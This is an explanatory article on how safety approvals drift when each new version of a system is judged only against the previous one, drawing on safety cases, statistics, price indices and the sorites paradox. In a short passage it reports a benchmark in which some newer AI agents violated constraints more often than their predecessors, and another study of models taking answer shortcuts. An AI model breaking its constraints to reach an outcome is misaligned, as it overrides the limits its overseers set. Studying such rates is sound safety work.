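# Cumulative drift in chains of similarity-based safety arguments

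## Approving a new version by comparing it with the last one

In safety assurance, cumulative drift is the gap between a system in use and the last version that anyone assessed in full. It builds up when reviewers accept each new version because it is similar to an earlier one. This practice is common for products that change in steps, such as medicines, medical devices, aircraft, railways and software, and it now extends to large AI models. Even if each approval is careful, reviewers can end up accepting a system they would have rejected had they assessed it from scratch.

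### What a safety case contains

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the formal introduction of safety cases to Britain's nuclear industry in 1965. Other industries adopted them after a series of accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, when engineers came to doubt that following design rules made a plant or a railway safe.

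*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into four parts. The objectives define "safe enough", for example as a chance below one in ten million per year of causing an event that kills a thousand people or more. The evidence includes test results, expert judgments and mathematical models, and the arguments explain why that evidence shows that the system meets the objectives. The scope states which system, safeguards, users and time period the case covers. The developer carries the burden of proof, since a system counts as unsafe until someone argues convincingly that it is safe.

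Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both included safety cases in their safety frameworks, though Feakins and colleagues object to how AI researchers have adopted the idea. In older industries, the safety case is developed alongside the system from first design to decommissioning, whereas AI safety cases mostly argue that a finished model is fit for release. Developers need to renew such a case for each new release, and they release often, so they repeatedly face the question of how much of the old case they may carry over.

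### The similarity argument

A full assessment supports the claim that a version is safe with evidence about that version, without relying on its similarity to anything else. Some arguments require less work. Buhl and colleagues name three broad kinds of safety argument, adapted from European railway rules: a direct estimate of the risk, conformity with guidelines, and comparison with another system. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives a very short form of the comparison argument: X is similar to Y, Y is safe, therefore X is safe. In the case considered here, Y is an earlier version of X.

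1. The earlier version was acceptable.
2. The new version differs from it only in certain listed ways.
3. Those differences are too small, or of the wrong kind, to matter for safety.
4. So the new version is acceptable.

This is a similarity argument. The earlier version in step 1 is the baseline, and the margin is the largest difference from it that still counts as close enough. Some margins are numbers, but many are a reviewer's sense of what is minor.

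Lee and colleagues use a diagnostic tool for hospitals as one example. It has the same model architecture and data checks as a tool that hospitals have used safely for two years, and only the interface has changed, so the developer infers that the new tool is also safe. This inference depends almost entirely on the assumption that the interface change doesn't affect safety. Clinicians read the tool's results through its interface, so a layout that hides a warning could cause harm even if the model is unchanged.

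The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) No 402/2013* (2013) lets a company changing part of a railway compare the new system with a "reference system" already in service. The reference system must have proved acceptably safe in use, so that it would still qualify for approval today. It must also have similar functions and interfaces to the new system and run under similar operating and environmental conditions. If it meets these requirements, the hazards it covers count as acceptable in the new system too. This saves work, because the company may limit its search for hazards to confirming that the reference system is relevant and identifying where the new system differs from it. For those differences, the company must show at least the same level of safety or add safety measures.

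### Questions for a reviewer

Logicians call this reasoning argument from analogy. Walton (2014), in *Argumentation Schemes for Argument from Analogy*, treats such an argument as plausible until someone finds a weak point. To look for one, Walton suggests asking whether differences between the cases undercut the likeness, whether the conclusion was right in the original case, and whether another similar case came out differently. These questions are fairly practical when the cases are successive versions of a system.

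A reviewer should first ask how the versions are similar. Walton borrows a textbook example in which Lucy expects good mileage from a Chevrolet because her friend Tom's new Chevrolet gets it. Her argument is no stronger if both cars have tinted windows and vinyl upholstery, but it may fail if hers has a turbocharger and his does not. Versions of a product likewise tend to share many obvious features, such as the name, the supplier and most of the design, but the similarities that matter are in whatever the hazard depends on.

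The comparison also depends on how similarity is measured. In Lee and colleagues' template for updated AI systems, the developer shows "no statistically significant degradation" against the prior version on safety benchmarks. This is weaker than it sounds, because a short or insensitive test will also find no significant degradation. Their template for systems that lack any agreed right answer is stricter, because the developer has to show, with a stated level of confidence, that any shortfall against the comparator stays within a set margin.

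For a long series, it matters most whether the baseline itself ever had a full assessment. Lee and colleagues describe a language model that updates two earlier versions, both used safely in production for over a year. The new model matches or beats their benchmark scores, so the developer infers that it is safe. The scenario leaves out how the two earlier versions were approved. The railway conditions leave the same gap. A reference system must have a good record and meet today's requirements, but it may itself have entered service by comparison with an older system.

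A good safety record is evidence about the system as it was and as people used it at the time. In 2006 a British military Nimrod aircraft caught fire in mid-air over Afghanistan, fed by leaked fuel, and all fourteen people aboard died. Yuan and Kelly recount in *Argument Schemes in Computer System Safety Engineering* (2011) that the aircraft's safety case had rated a fuel leak "Improbable" based on in-service data. One question they would ask of any argument from past data is whether later changes have made the past a poor guide. That question is relevant to the Nimrod because it had been modified to refuel in flight.

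Walton's remaining question, about similar cases that came out differently, can be answered for AI models. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) compares older and newer models from nine product families on the same 40 scenarios, with the same panel of four judges. The newer model had a lower misconduct rate in five families and a higher one in four. Nine pairs are too few to establish how often successors are worse in general, but they are enough to show that we shouldn't presume a successor is at least as safe as the model it replaces.

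### Why the practice is reasonable

There are still good reasons to use similarity arguments. Most changes to most systems are small, and requiring a full assessment after each one would make repairs as expensive as redesigns, so developers would put off fixing known faults. A version that has been in service for years has also met rare conditions that no test before release would have reached, and ignoring that experience would make the next safety case worse. ASEMS's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024), the UK Ministry of Defence's guidance for its equipment projects, lets one report cover several minor variants of a system. It also allows projects to build on existing safety data, provided the contractor demonstrates that data about past use applies to the updated system.

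In conventional engineering, people can often trace what a change has affected. Jaradat and Graydon (2014), in *An Approach to Maintaining Safety Case Evidence After A System Change*, propose labeling each piece of evidence with the versions of the design documents from which engineers produced it. In their example, an engineer simplifies the software of a fuel-monitoring system for heavy road vehicles by moving some tasks from one process to another. A tool can then use the labels to find that an earlier check for a kind of software deadlock relied on the old design, and flag that check for repetition. Engineers can keep evidence whose inputs have not changed and redo the rest. This principle is sound, although Jaradat and Graydon had not yet built or tried the tool.

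Machine learning makes the tracing much harder. Picardi, Hawkins and colleagues at the University of York took up the problem in *Transfer Assurance for Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems* (2023). They had earlier developed a six-stage method for building the safety case of a learned component, such as the part of a self-driving car that recognizes pedestrians. Developers want to retrain such components as new data comes in, but even a small change in the training data can alter the result unpredictably. The practice at the time was therefore to repeat the whole method for each retraining.

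Their alternative, transfer assurance, is inspired by a training technique in which engineers freeze large parts of a neural network and retrain only some of its layers. With retraining confined this way, parts of the safety case might stay fixed too. If the component had to learn to recognize a new subclass of object, the developers would have to justify the new data and labels, but perhaps not repeat their work on the historic data or the frozen layers. Monitors in the running system would check whether the assumptions behind the original case still held, and people would judge the impact whenever one failed.

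The proposal is sensible, but Picardi and colleagues acknowledged in the 2023 paper that much of it remained to be done. They did not yet have a strategy for partly assuring models that learn in increments, where savings would matter most. Freezing a layer also does not remove the original reason for a full assessment after every retraining, which was that small changes have unpredictable effects. The system's behavior still depends on the frozen and retrained parts together.

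By January 2026, comparison between versions was part of a ready-made template for safety arguments. Lee and colleagues' template for systems under continual change starts with the claim that the system "remains acceptably safe after update U". The developer supports this claim with a formal change-control procedure, a benchmark comparison with the prior version or another system, ongoing safety indicators that must stay within bounds declared beforehand, and an audit trail of approvals. The indicators help counter drift because their bounds stay fixed when the baseline changes, but the comparison has no fixed reference point. Lee and colleagues warn that analogies weaken as systems diverge in architecture or context, yet a developer who follows their template can use the immediately preceding version as the baseline every time.

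### Chains and stars

Suppose a system has five successive versions and only the first had a full assessment. In one pattern, the reviewer compares each later version with the one just before it, from version 2 with version 1 through to version 5 with version 4. These four comparisons form a chain. Each is a predecessor comparison, meaning that its baseline is the previous version, whether or not that version ever had a full assessment.

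In the other pattern, the reviewer compares versions 2, 3, 4 and 5 each with version 1, so the lines form a star centred on version 1. These are anchored comparisons, which always use the last fully assessed version as the baseline, no matter how many versions have come since.

The tests and the margin can be the same in the star and the chain, but the support for step 1 of the argument, that the earlier version was acceptable, is different. In the star, that support is always a full assessment. In the chain, version 5 is accepted because version 4 was, version 4 because version 3 was, and so on, so the only direct evidence of safety is the assessment of version 1, four comparisons earlier.

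Chains are popular because the predecessor is the version customers are using now, its test results are recent, and the list of differences is short enough to read. In a star, where each version is compared with version 1, the list grows with every release, old tests stop running on new versions, and eventually some version falls outside the margin. The developer must then carry out a new full assessment, and that version becomes the center of the next star. This is inconvenient, but it is the reason to use a star, because a chain of short steps may never trigger a new full assessment.

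### Three things that can drift

System drift is accumulated change in the system itself since its last full assessment. For example, an electrician inspects the wiring of a house and passes it. Over the next ten years the owner adds a socket in the kitchen, lights in the garden, an electric shower and a car charger. No single addition seemed to need a new inspection, but the electrician's certificate no longer describes the current installation.

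Changes in what reviewers accept can also accumulate (standard drift), even if the written criterion stays the same. For example, a family has a written rule that leftovers go in the bin after three days. Somebody eats them on the fourth day and is fine, so four days becomes usual, and later five, but nobody changes the written rule.

Context drift is accumulated change in who uses a system and in how and where they use it. Picardi and colleagues give the example of speech recognition trained on adult voices. If it is used in a home where the children gradually take over most of the talking, its safety case no longer covers its main users, even though the code hasn't changed. The defense guidance in ASEMS lists changes in a system's role or operating environment, along with physical modifications, among the reasons to revise a safety case. It also includes the reminder that "previously considered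 safe systems can become unsafe over time".

Every comparison in a chain can be correct while the conclusion at the end is false. Each reviewer correctly finds that the new version is within the margin of the previous one, but small differences in the same direction add up, and nobody is responsible for comparing the newest version with the one whose safety rests on its own evidence. To trust the chain anyway, a reviewer needs something like the tolerance premise, the claim that a small enough change never makes an acceptable system unacceptable. That claim fails if it is applied enough times. The reviewers' standard and the system's surroundings may also change, and a list of differences between two neighboring versions doesn't record either change.

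## Why small differences add up

A similarity argument concludes that a new version is acceptable because it is similar to the previous accepted version. For this to work across a chain of versions, the relation between neighboring versions must be transitive, meaning that if it holds between A and B and between B and C, it also holds between A and C. "Heavier than" and "exactly as heavy as" are transitive, but "about as heavy as" is not. A reviewer's judgment that two versions are "close enough" is not transitive either.

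Henri Poincaré gives the classic example in *Science and Hypothesis*. People feel no difference between weights of 10 and 11 grams, or between 11 and 12, but they can easily tell 10 from 12. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Preferences* uses a longer series of 1,000 cups of coffee, each with one more grain of sugar than the last. Nobody can taste the difference between two neighboring cups, but anyone can taste it between the first and the last.

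### How far a chain can travel

Suppose reviewers give a system a hazard score, where higher is worse. The fully assessed version scores 20, any score above 35 is unacceptable, and the margin is 2 points.

With predecessor comparisons, the first release after the assessment may score 22, the second 24 and the third 26. In general, n steps that each stay within a margin d allow a total difference of up to n × d. The seventh release can therefore score 34, and the eighth can score 36, which is over the limit, even though no reviewer has approved a rise of more than 2 points. With anchored comparisons, the total difference never exceeds d, however many releases there are. A second release scoring 24 would be 4 points from the baseline, so the reviewer would refuse it or ask for a full assessment.

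The product n × d is a worst case, and most chains will drift less than that. But the approvals alone guarantee no tighter limit. After ten approvals, a reviewer who knows nothing else can say only that the score is no higher than 40.

Lonkar (2026), in *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents*, proves both results for AI agents that rewrite their own prompts, memory and tools. If every accepted version must stay within a set tolerance of one unchanging reference, no version can be worse than that reference by more than the tolerance. If the operators replace the reference with a version they have only compared with the old one, each replacement adds its own tolerance to the total. With a tolerance of 2 points for each version and 2 for each replacement, three replacements allow a version to be up to 8 points worse than the original reference. Replacing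 the reference at every release would let differences add up as they do in a chain. Fully assessing each new reference avoids this accumulation.

The margin also has to measure the hazard itself, not the size of the edit. Swapping an agent's language model may take one line in a configuration file, but it can change the agent's behavior a lot. Sun, Zeng and Wang (2026), in *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts*, cite a hypothesis-testing agent whose false positive rate on one benchmark rose from 0.082 to 0.780 after its developers replaced Claude Sonnet 3.5 with Claude Haiku 3.5.

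### Direction matters more than step size

Few developers would use the whole margin in the same direction every time. If the changes between releases vary randomly around zero, increases and decreases partly cancel, and the typical distance from the starting score grows only with the square root of the number of releases. If each change has a standard deviation of 1 point, the standard deviation after eight releases is about 2.8 points, far less than the 15 points between the starting score and the limit.

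A small but steady upward trend changes this. Steps that average +1 use only half the margin, but they bring the score to the limit at the fifteenth release, on average. Steps of a full 2 points do little harm at first if a coin toss decides whether each one goes up or down. By the eighth release, the score can have crossed the limit only if all eight steps went up.

| Steps | Score after eight releases | When the score reaches the limit |
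|---|---|---|
| +2 every time | 36 | Crosses at the eighth release |
| Averaging +1, standard deviation 1 | About 28, with a spread of 2.8 | On average at the fifteenth release |
| +2 or −2 by coin toss | About 20, with a spread of 5.7 | 1 chance in 256 by the eighth release |
| Averaging 0, standard deviation 1 | About 20, with a spread of 2.8 | The spread equals the 15-point gap only after 225 releases |

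To judge where a chain is heading, a reviewer should check whether past steps went in the same direction, as well as how large they were. Six rises of half a point in a row are more worrying than a rise of 2 followed by a fall of 2.

Steps tend to go in the same direction when the same incentive applies at each one. In a thought experiment by the philosopher Warren Quinn, retold in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a person has a pain device implanted in their body. Each week they can turn it up one setting, which increases the pain negligibly and earns them $10,000, but they can never turn it down. After enough weeks, they would gladly return all the money to go back to zero. A developer who loosens a check to make a product slightly faster has a similar incentive, because the same trade is attractive again at the next release.

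The shared direction can also be good. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) measured how often successive AI models used shortcuts to answer hard science questions instead of reasoning properly. The rate fell with each new version in OpenAI's GPT series and Google's Gemini Pro series. In Anthropic's Claude Opus series, it fell twice and then rose with the newest version, 4.8. Six of the seven changes were decreases, which looks more like a common direction than chance, although seven is a small number.

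### Measurement error and doubt

Reviewers also have to estimate the scores, and their errors accumulate. Suppose they measure the difference between neighboring versions with a standard error of 1.5 points at each link, and the errors are independent. The estimated total change over ten links then has a standard error of 1.5 × √10, or about 4.7 points. Comparing the tenth release directly with the baseline has a standard error of only 1.5 points.

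This assumes that reviewers measure each link afresh. If they instead score each version once on the same test and reuse the scores, the intermediate errors cancel when they add up the differences, leaving only the errors in the first and last scores. But the sum is then the last score minus the first, which amounts to an anchored comparison.

Exam boards have the same problem when they equate tests, adjusting scores so that results from different editions are interchangeable. Guo, Liu and colleagues (2011), in *Multiple Linking in Equating and Random Scale Drift*, studied 44 administrations of the SAT, the American college admission test. When they linked each edition to only one earlier edition, the score conversions moved further from the official ones as the chain grew. They explain this as a random walk, in which each equating adds a small random error to those before it. Dorans and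 Haberman (2011), in *Sources of Score Scale Inconsistency*, find that random variation can add up to a substantial shift even when the samples are large and the editions are nearly identical.

Errors, like steps, are worse when they share a direction. If every link understates the rise in hazard by half a point, ten links together understate it by 5 points. One possible cause is a change in the measuring instrument. Developers often use a second AI model to judge a system's answers, and *Who Drifted* (2026) points out that the provider may update this judge without notice. It proposes having the judge regularly score a fixed set of human-labeled items. Changes to the system under test don't affect these items, so if the judge's scores on them change, the judge itself has changed.

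Suppose each approval also has a 5% chance of being wrong. Over ten links, the chance that at least one approval is wrong could be as high as 50%, so the chance that all ten are right is only guaranteed to be at least 50%. If the errors are independent, the chance that all ten are right is 0.95^10, or about 60%. Without assuming independence, the guarantee falls to zero after twenty links. One wrong approval need not make the final system unsafe, because other steps may have used less than their full margin, but the chain no longer supports the claim that every step was within the margin.

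*Who Improves the Robot?* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) applies the same addition to robots that improve themselves in successive rounds. The errors need not be independent, but each round's figure must be valid for the robot as it is in that round, so an estimate from an obsolete model does not qualify.

The 5% figure may be too low if the developer tries many candidates and releases one that passes. *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback* (Zhang, Wu and Qian, 2026) simulated a developer with 100 candidates, each slightly worse than the rules allowed. A test with a 5% error rate let at least one through in 97.5% of trials. Dividing the permitted error rate among the 100 candidates reduced this to 3.0%.

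### Tests that cannot detect a single step

Suppose the reviewers' test detects only differences of 3 points or more, and every release adds 2 points. A predecessor comparison never detects the change, even when the system crosses the limit at the eighth release. An anchored comparison using the same test detects it at the second release, when the system differs from the baseline by 4 points.

Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn to Reject Their Own Bad Reasoning Steps?*, measured a decline of this kind within an AI model's single attempt at a math problem. After each paragraph of reasoning, they restarted the model many times from that point to estimate its chance of still reaching the right answer. The estimate fell from 0.891 to 0.188 over the whole attempt. The total fall was clear, but they could not distinguish the effect of any single paragraph from noise.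 The average change per paragraph was about 0.05, and reliably detecting a change of that size would have taken roughly 1,600 restarts from the point before the paragraph and another 1,600 from the point after it. The same statistics apply when the steps are product releases instead of paragraphs of reasoning.

As with Lee and colleagues' benchmark template, a finding of "no significant difference" may only mean that the test was too weak to detect one. Zhang and colleagues compare two rules. The first approves a release unless the results show that it is worse by more than the margin. The second, a non-inferiority test, approves it only if the results show that any decline is within the margin.

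Suppose a release actually adds 4 points of hazard, twice the margin, and the test has a standard error of 1.5 points. At the usual 95% confidence level, the first rule approves this release about 62% of the time, while the non-inferiority test approves it about once in 700 times. If the standard error doubles to 3 points, the first rule approves it 84% of the time, so a developer who tests less carefully is more likely to pass.

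Zhang and colleagues found an even larger gap in a simulation with 32 separate groups of test cases, one of which had declined by a tenth more than the tolerance. The first rule allowed release in 99.7% of trials, while the non-inferiority test allowed it in 2.6%. A single release with such a small excess would do little harm, but in a chain the same thing can happen at every link.

With an error of 1.5 points and a margin of 2, the stricter rule rejects an unchanged version about 62% of the time. When Zhang and colleagues tried a strict rule on small networks that read handwritten digits, it rejected every candidate, including those from a round of further training that had raised average accuracy. They had only 35 to 37 test examples per digit, too few to show that any candidate was within their tolerance. Even perfect non-inferiority tests only keep each step within the margin, so the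 margins still add up. Simulations of successive drug trials showed the same effect.

Monitoring systems can catch some slow declines by comparing scores over longer periods. *MOSS* (2026), a framework for monitoring search and recommendation systems, compares each new run with the average of the past 7 days and warns if the score drops by 1.5 points. A second check compares the 7-day average with a 30-day average and warns at a gap of 1 point. This catches declines too slow for the first check, but the 30-day average also falls as scores fall. With even traffic, a steady loss of 0.05 points a day keeps the two averages only about 0.6 points apart, so neither check would detect it.

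Factory engineers use cumulative sum charts to detect gradual changes. *CUSUM Control Charts*, the manual for the statistics program JMP, explains that these charts can detect small shifts that build up without any sudden jump. The charts add deviations together instead of judging each one separately. If the deviations are measured from a fixed target, the chart is in effect anchored to that target.

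### Differences nobody measures

These figures all concern a hazard that reviewers measure, but a system can also change in ways that don't affect its measured score. Averages hide many such changes. Suppose a product works in ten languages, and each release raises the scores of nine by 1 point and lowers the tenth by 5. The average rises by 0.4 points with each release. After eight releases, it is 3.2 points higher, while the tenth language's score is 40 points lower.

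Coarse categories have a similar effect. *RADE* (2026) proposes measuring change between consecutive versions of an AI system as the share of requests where the new version chooses a different type of outcome, such as answering, declining or passing the request to a person. If both versions answer a medical question, the measure records no change, even if the old answer was right and the new one is dangerous. *RADE* therefore recommends also scoring whether the answers are correct.

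Even a perfect match on detailed tests proves little about how a product behaves outside them. Sun and colleagues describe an extreme version that makes the same decisions as a sound predecessor on every stored test case and the wrong decision everywhere else. No real product is likely to be this extreme, but developers push successive versions in that direction when they tune them against the same stored cases. Using new test cases for each release reduces this risk.

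Anchored comparisons limit the total change only in the properties that the tests cover. An untested property can change as much when every version is compared with the same anchor as when each version is compared with the one before it. A full assessment lets reviewers ask what else has become relevant since the last one, including changes in who uses the system.

### Price indices and chain drift

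A chain of comparisons can show a change even when the end is the same as the start. Economists discovered this with price indices, which summarize overall price changes. Statisticians can compare each month with a fixed base month, or compare each month with the one before and multiply the results. The second method sometimes shows a large change after all prices have returned to their starting point. Economists call this error chain drift.

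*Scanner Data, Elementary Price Indexes and the Chain Drift Problem* (Diewert, 2021) gives an example with two products over four periods. Normally, both cost 1 and shoppers buy 10 units of the first and 100 of the second. In period 2 the first product goes on sale at half price, and shoppers stock up with 5,000 units. In period 3 its price returns to normal, but they buy only 1 unit because they still have plenty left. By period 4 they are buying 10 again, so every price and quantity is the same as in period 1.

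The Laspeyres index, a common formula, compares prices in two periods using the quantities people bought in the earlier one. From period 1 to period 2, the cost of the normal basket falls from 110 to 105, a factor of 0.955. From period 2 to period 3, the basket contains the 5,000 sale units, and its cost rises from 2,600 to 5,100, a factor of 1.962. Prices do not change in the last step. Multiplying the factors gives 1.872, so the chained index shows a rise of 87%, although prices did not rise overall. The Paasche index, which uses the later quantities, gives 0.512. The Fisher index, which averages the two and which many economists prefer, gives 0.979. With period 1 as a fixed base, all three return to 1.

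Each link here is correct for its own basket, but the basket changes from link to link. Safety comparisons have the same weakness if reviewers choose new tests for each pair of versions, for example by focusing on whatever just changed. The reported differences then measure different things, so their sum can show an improvement or a decline that never happened.

A simple way to check for cumulative drift is to end the chain where it began. The economist Correa Walsh proposed adding an artificial last period, identical to the first, and seeing whether the chained price index returns to 1. In *Using the Circular Equating Paradigm for Comparison of Linear Equating Models*, Gafni and Melamed used a chain of exam equatings that began and ended with the same test, so any difference at the end had to be error. A software developer could treat the original version as the next release, compare it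 with the current one, and see whether all the reported changes add up to zero.

Chain drift is not always large. *Chain drift in the Chained Consumer Price Index* estimates that it adds 0.11 percent to price change in the main chained index for the United States, although some narrower indices drift more. Chaining is also useful when products change. Diewert notes that in many economies 2 or 3 percent of the products in a price survey disappear every month, so a fixed base soon includes many products that are no longer sold. Similarly, an old version of a software product can become a poor comparison for a new one that does different things.

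### When a chain is sound

A chain works if every step preserves the relevant property exactly, because exact sameness is transitive. Sun and colleagues apply this principle to AI agents that analyze data. Suppose an agent can only choose among a fixed set of analyses, each carried out by fixed code. The reviewers calculate how often at least one of those analyses would give a false positive. No language model choosing among them can produce false positives more often than that. The developer can then replace the model a hundred times without repeating the check, provided the set of analyses stays the same. The guarantee covers only false positives in the situations the reviewers examined, but for those it does not weaken as the chain grows.

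Requiring each release to be "no worse than" the last also prevents drift if the margin is zero and the comparison has no error. Philosophers normally treat "at least as good as" as transitive. If no release scores higher than the one before it, none can score above the original 20. But real measurements have error. With a standard error of 1.5 points, a reviewer who wants 95% confidence that a release is no worse must measure an improvement of about 2.5 points, so an unchanged release would pass only one time in twenty.

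The "no worse" condition must also hold separately for each kind of hazard. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a person choosing among three boxes of Christmas ornaments, each with a red, a blue and a green ball. The person prefers box 1 to box 2 for its red ball, box 2 to box 3 for its green ball, and box 3 to box 1 for its blue ball. These preferences go in a circle because a different color decides each comparison. Reviewers' choices can also go in a circle if they accept each release as "better overall" for a different reason.

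Finally, the margins can shrink so that their sum stays bounded. With 15 points between the starting score and the limit, the first margin could be 7.5 points, the second 3.75, and each later one half the one before. The margins would never total more than 15 points, however many releases follow. But the tenth would be about 0.015 points, far below what a test with an error of 1.5 could check, so the developer would need a new full assessment long before then. Zhang and colleagues suggest the simpler method of keeping a cumulative budget and subtracting each tolerated decline from it.

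Shrinking the permitted chance of error takes much less testing than shrinking the margins. Sun and colleagues make this chance inversely proportional to the square of the update number. If the total allowance is 5%, the first update gets about 3%, the second 0.8% and the tenth 0.03%, and the sum stays within 5% however many updates follow. The amount of testing grows only with the logarithm of the update number. Lonkar uses the same kind of schedule. The schedule limits the chance of wrong approvals but not the total of the margins, so Sun and colleagues also check every version against a fixed ceiling on false positives instead of against its predecessor.

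The checks were tested on two AI agents. The first judged whether two drug products deliver the same dose to the body, and the second decided whether to launch new features in a shopping app. An AI model proposed ten rounds of updates to each agent, and the target was a false-positive rate of at most 5%. Without the checks, the rate reached 9.8% for the first agent and 18.3% for the second. With them, the rates stayed at or below 4.5% and 4.4%, and the agents kept 82% and 96% of the best valid updates' power to detect real effects.

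## The sorites paradox and the claim that one small change never matters

A reviewer who trusts a long chain of similarity arguments relies on the tolerance premise, that one small change never matters. Premises like this lead to the sorites paradox, or paradox of the heap, named after *soros*, the Greek word for heap. Historians usually credit it to Eubulides, a Greek philosopher of the fourth century BC.

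The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997), revised in August 2025, illustrates the paradox with grains of wheat. One grain does not make a heap. If one grain doesn't, then two don't, because a single grain can't make the difference. If two don't, then three don't. After 999,999 such steps, a million grains don't make a heap either, which is absurd. The argument also works in reverse. A million grains make a heap, and removing one grain from a heap always leaves a heap, so a single grain is a heap.

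Each step uses only the rule that if A is true, and A implies B, then B is true, so the obvious premise to reject is the general claim that one grain never matters. Graff (1997), in *The Phenomena of Vagueness*, explains why rejecting that claim does not fully resolve the paradox. Suppose someone replaces it with a list of 9,999 separate claims, starting with "if 10,000 grains can form a heap, so can 9,999". At least one must be false, but nobody can say which. Graff holds that any solution should explain why nobody can identify the false claim, and also why the general claim seemed so convincing.

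### The argument about releases

The same argument can approve any number of releases.

1. Version 1 is acceptably safe.
2. If a version is acceptably safe, so is any version that differs from it only slightly.
3. Each version differs only slightly from the one before.
4. So version 50 is acceptably safe.

The full assessment supports line 1, and the predecessor comparisons support line 3. Line 2 is the tolerance premise, and usually nobody has tested it or even written it down. Each reviewer claims only that one particular difference is too small to matter. But 49 such claims, one for each update, have the same effect as the general premise, as Graff's list does for the heap.

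The premise can also be used against the developer. If a small change never makes an acceptable version unacceptable, then undoing a small change never makes an unacceptable version acceptable. A critic who showed that version 50 is unacceptable could therefore work back, one release at a time, and conclude that version 1 was unacceptable too, despite its full assessment.

The encyclopedia entry gives three conditions for a sorites. First, the values must form a finite series, ordered along a dimension that decides whether a word applies, such as the number of hairs for "bald". Second, neighboring values must be indistinguishable or differ only slightly. Third, the word must be true of the first value and false of the last.

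Releases meet the ordering condition only roughly. A single hazard score would put versions in order, but a real system has many hazards, and an update may leak less private data while giving worse medical advice. Likewise, two color patches can differ in hue and brightness so that neither is clearly redder. Having several dimensions doesn't make a chain safer, because small steps along any of them can lead out of the acceptable range. Whether neighboring releases differ only slightly depends on the product. If a new version is a large jump, the similarity argument for it is weak because the two versions differ too much, and the paradox doesn't apply.

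The sorites argument and a safety argument for a chain of software releases differ most on the last condition. Everyone knows that a million grains of wheat make a heap, so anyone who hears the sorites argument knows that something has gone wrong. Reviewers do not know beforehand whether version 50 is unacceptable, since that is what they are supposed to find out, and the safety argument's conclusion may even be true. They therefore have to look for a mistake without an absurd result to alert them.

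### If the boundary is sharp but hidden

Most philosophers who try to solve the paradox reject the tolerance premise, but they disagree about how it fails. Epistemicists, most famously Timothy Williamson, think that removing one particular grain turns a heap into a non-heap, and that we can never know which grain it is. On this view, vagueness is a kind of ignorance. If "acceptably safe" works the same way, then a chain that ends in an unacceptable version contains one approval that went from an acceptable version to an unacceptable one, and comparing neighboring versions more closely won't reveal which approval it was.

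Williamson explains the ignorance with a margin-for-error principle, under which someone knows that a word applies to a case only if the word also applies to very slightly different cases. Égré (2006), in *Reliability, Margin for Error and Self-Knowledge*, traces the underlying idea to a dialogue by Plato. A pupil correctly starts "Theaetetus" with "Th" but starts "Theodorus" with a plain "T". Socrates and Theaetetus agree that the pupil doesn't know the first syllable of either name, even though one answer was right. A review board that correctly approves one version is in the pupil's position if it would also have approved a slightly worse version that was unacceptable.

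Applied to releases, the principle is that if reviewers *know* version 5 is safe, and version 6 differs only slightly, then version 6 *is* safe. This resembles the tolerance premise but supports the chain much less. It doesn't establish that anyone knows version 6 is safe, and without that knowledge reviewers can't apply the principle again to version 7.

To deduce from the principle that version 6 is safe, reviewers have to know that they know version 5 is safe. This is more demanding than knowing that version 5 is safe and accepting the principle.

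The hazard scores from the previous section show how much more demanding it is. Suppose the limit is 35 and the reviewers can't distinguish scores that are up to 2 points apart. They can know that a version is acceptable only if it scores 33 or less, because otherwise they couldn't rule out a score above the limit. They can know that they know it only if the version scores 31 or less, and each further layer of knowledge takes another 2 points. A version scoring 20 allows seven layers, and its score can rise by 2 points the same number of times without crossing the limit. Each release without new evidence uses up a layer, and further reasoning about the first assessment can't restore it.

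Williamson (2013), in *Very Improbable Knowing*, uses a model with three possibilities to show that someone can know something without knowing that they know it. To adapt the model to releases, suppose a version scores 32, 34 or 36, each equally likely beforehand, and reviewers can't tell neighboring scores apart. If the true score is 32, they can rule out 36, the only unacceptable score, so they know the version is acceptable. But they can't rule out 34, and if the score were 34, they couldn't rule out 36 and so wouldn't know the version is acceptable. On their own evidence, then, the chance that they know it is only one half. Williamson shows that adding more possibilities in the middle can bring this chance arbitrarily close to zero while they still know the version is acceptable.

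Here the reviewers are unsure about the system because its score could easily have been different. By contrast, Dorr (2005) points out in *Williamson on Epistemicism* that if 100 grains can make a heap, that could not have been otherwise, so the ordinary principle can't explain why nobody knows it. Williamson answers that people could easily have used the word "heap" slightly differently, which would have moved its boundary. Reviewers face both kinds of ignorance. They can learn more about the hazard from better tests, but not about where "acceptably safe" ends.

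Mahtani (2008), in *Williamson on inexact knowledge*, argues that the principle doesn't hold in every case of inexact knowledge, because sometimes the quantity has the same value in all the close cases. This objection doesn't help a chain of safety arguments, because where the principle fails, knowing that version 5 is safe doesn't even guarantee that version 6 is. Many people also find it hard to believe that ordinary words have exact hidden boundaries. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, even epistemicists grant that their view is intuitively implausible.

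### If many boundaries are permissible

Supervaluationists think that our use of a vague word permits many exact boundaries without singling one out, and that a statement is true if it is true on all of them. Suppose reasonable people could set the limit for a hazard score at 30, 35 or 40, and every release adds 2 points to an initial score of 20. The first unacceptable release is then the sixth, the eighth or the eleventh. Some approval was the first mistake on every permissible limit, so it is true that there was a first mistake. But which approval that was depends on the limit, so nobody can truthfully say which one it was.

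This fairly describes what happens after a chain has gone too far. An investigator can be certain that the reviewers went wrong and still be unable to say which approval was the first mistake. It also suggests a cautious policy of requiring a score that is acceptable under even the strictest permissible limit. In the example, the fifth release scores 30 and passes, but the sixth has to wait for a full assessment.

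Graff objects that supervaluationists don't explain why the tolerance premise is so tempting. The arbitrary choice of boundary can't be the whole explanation, because which straw breaks the camel's back is also fairly arbitrary, yet everyone accepts that some straw does. Engineers already think about loads this way, and a reviewer could do the same for other hazards.

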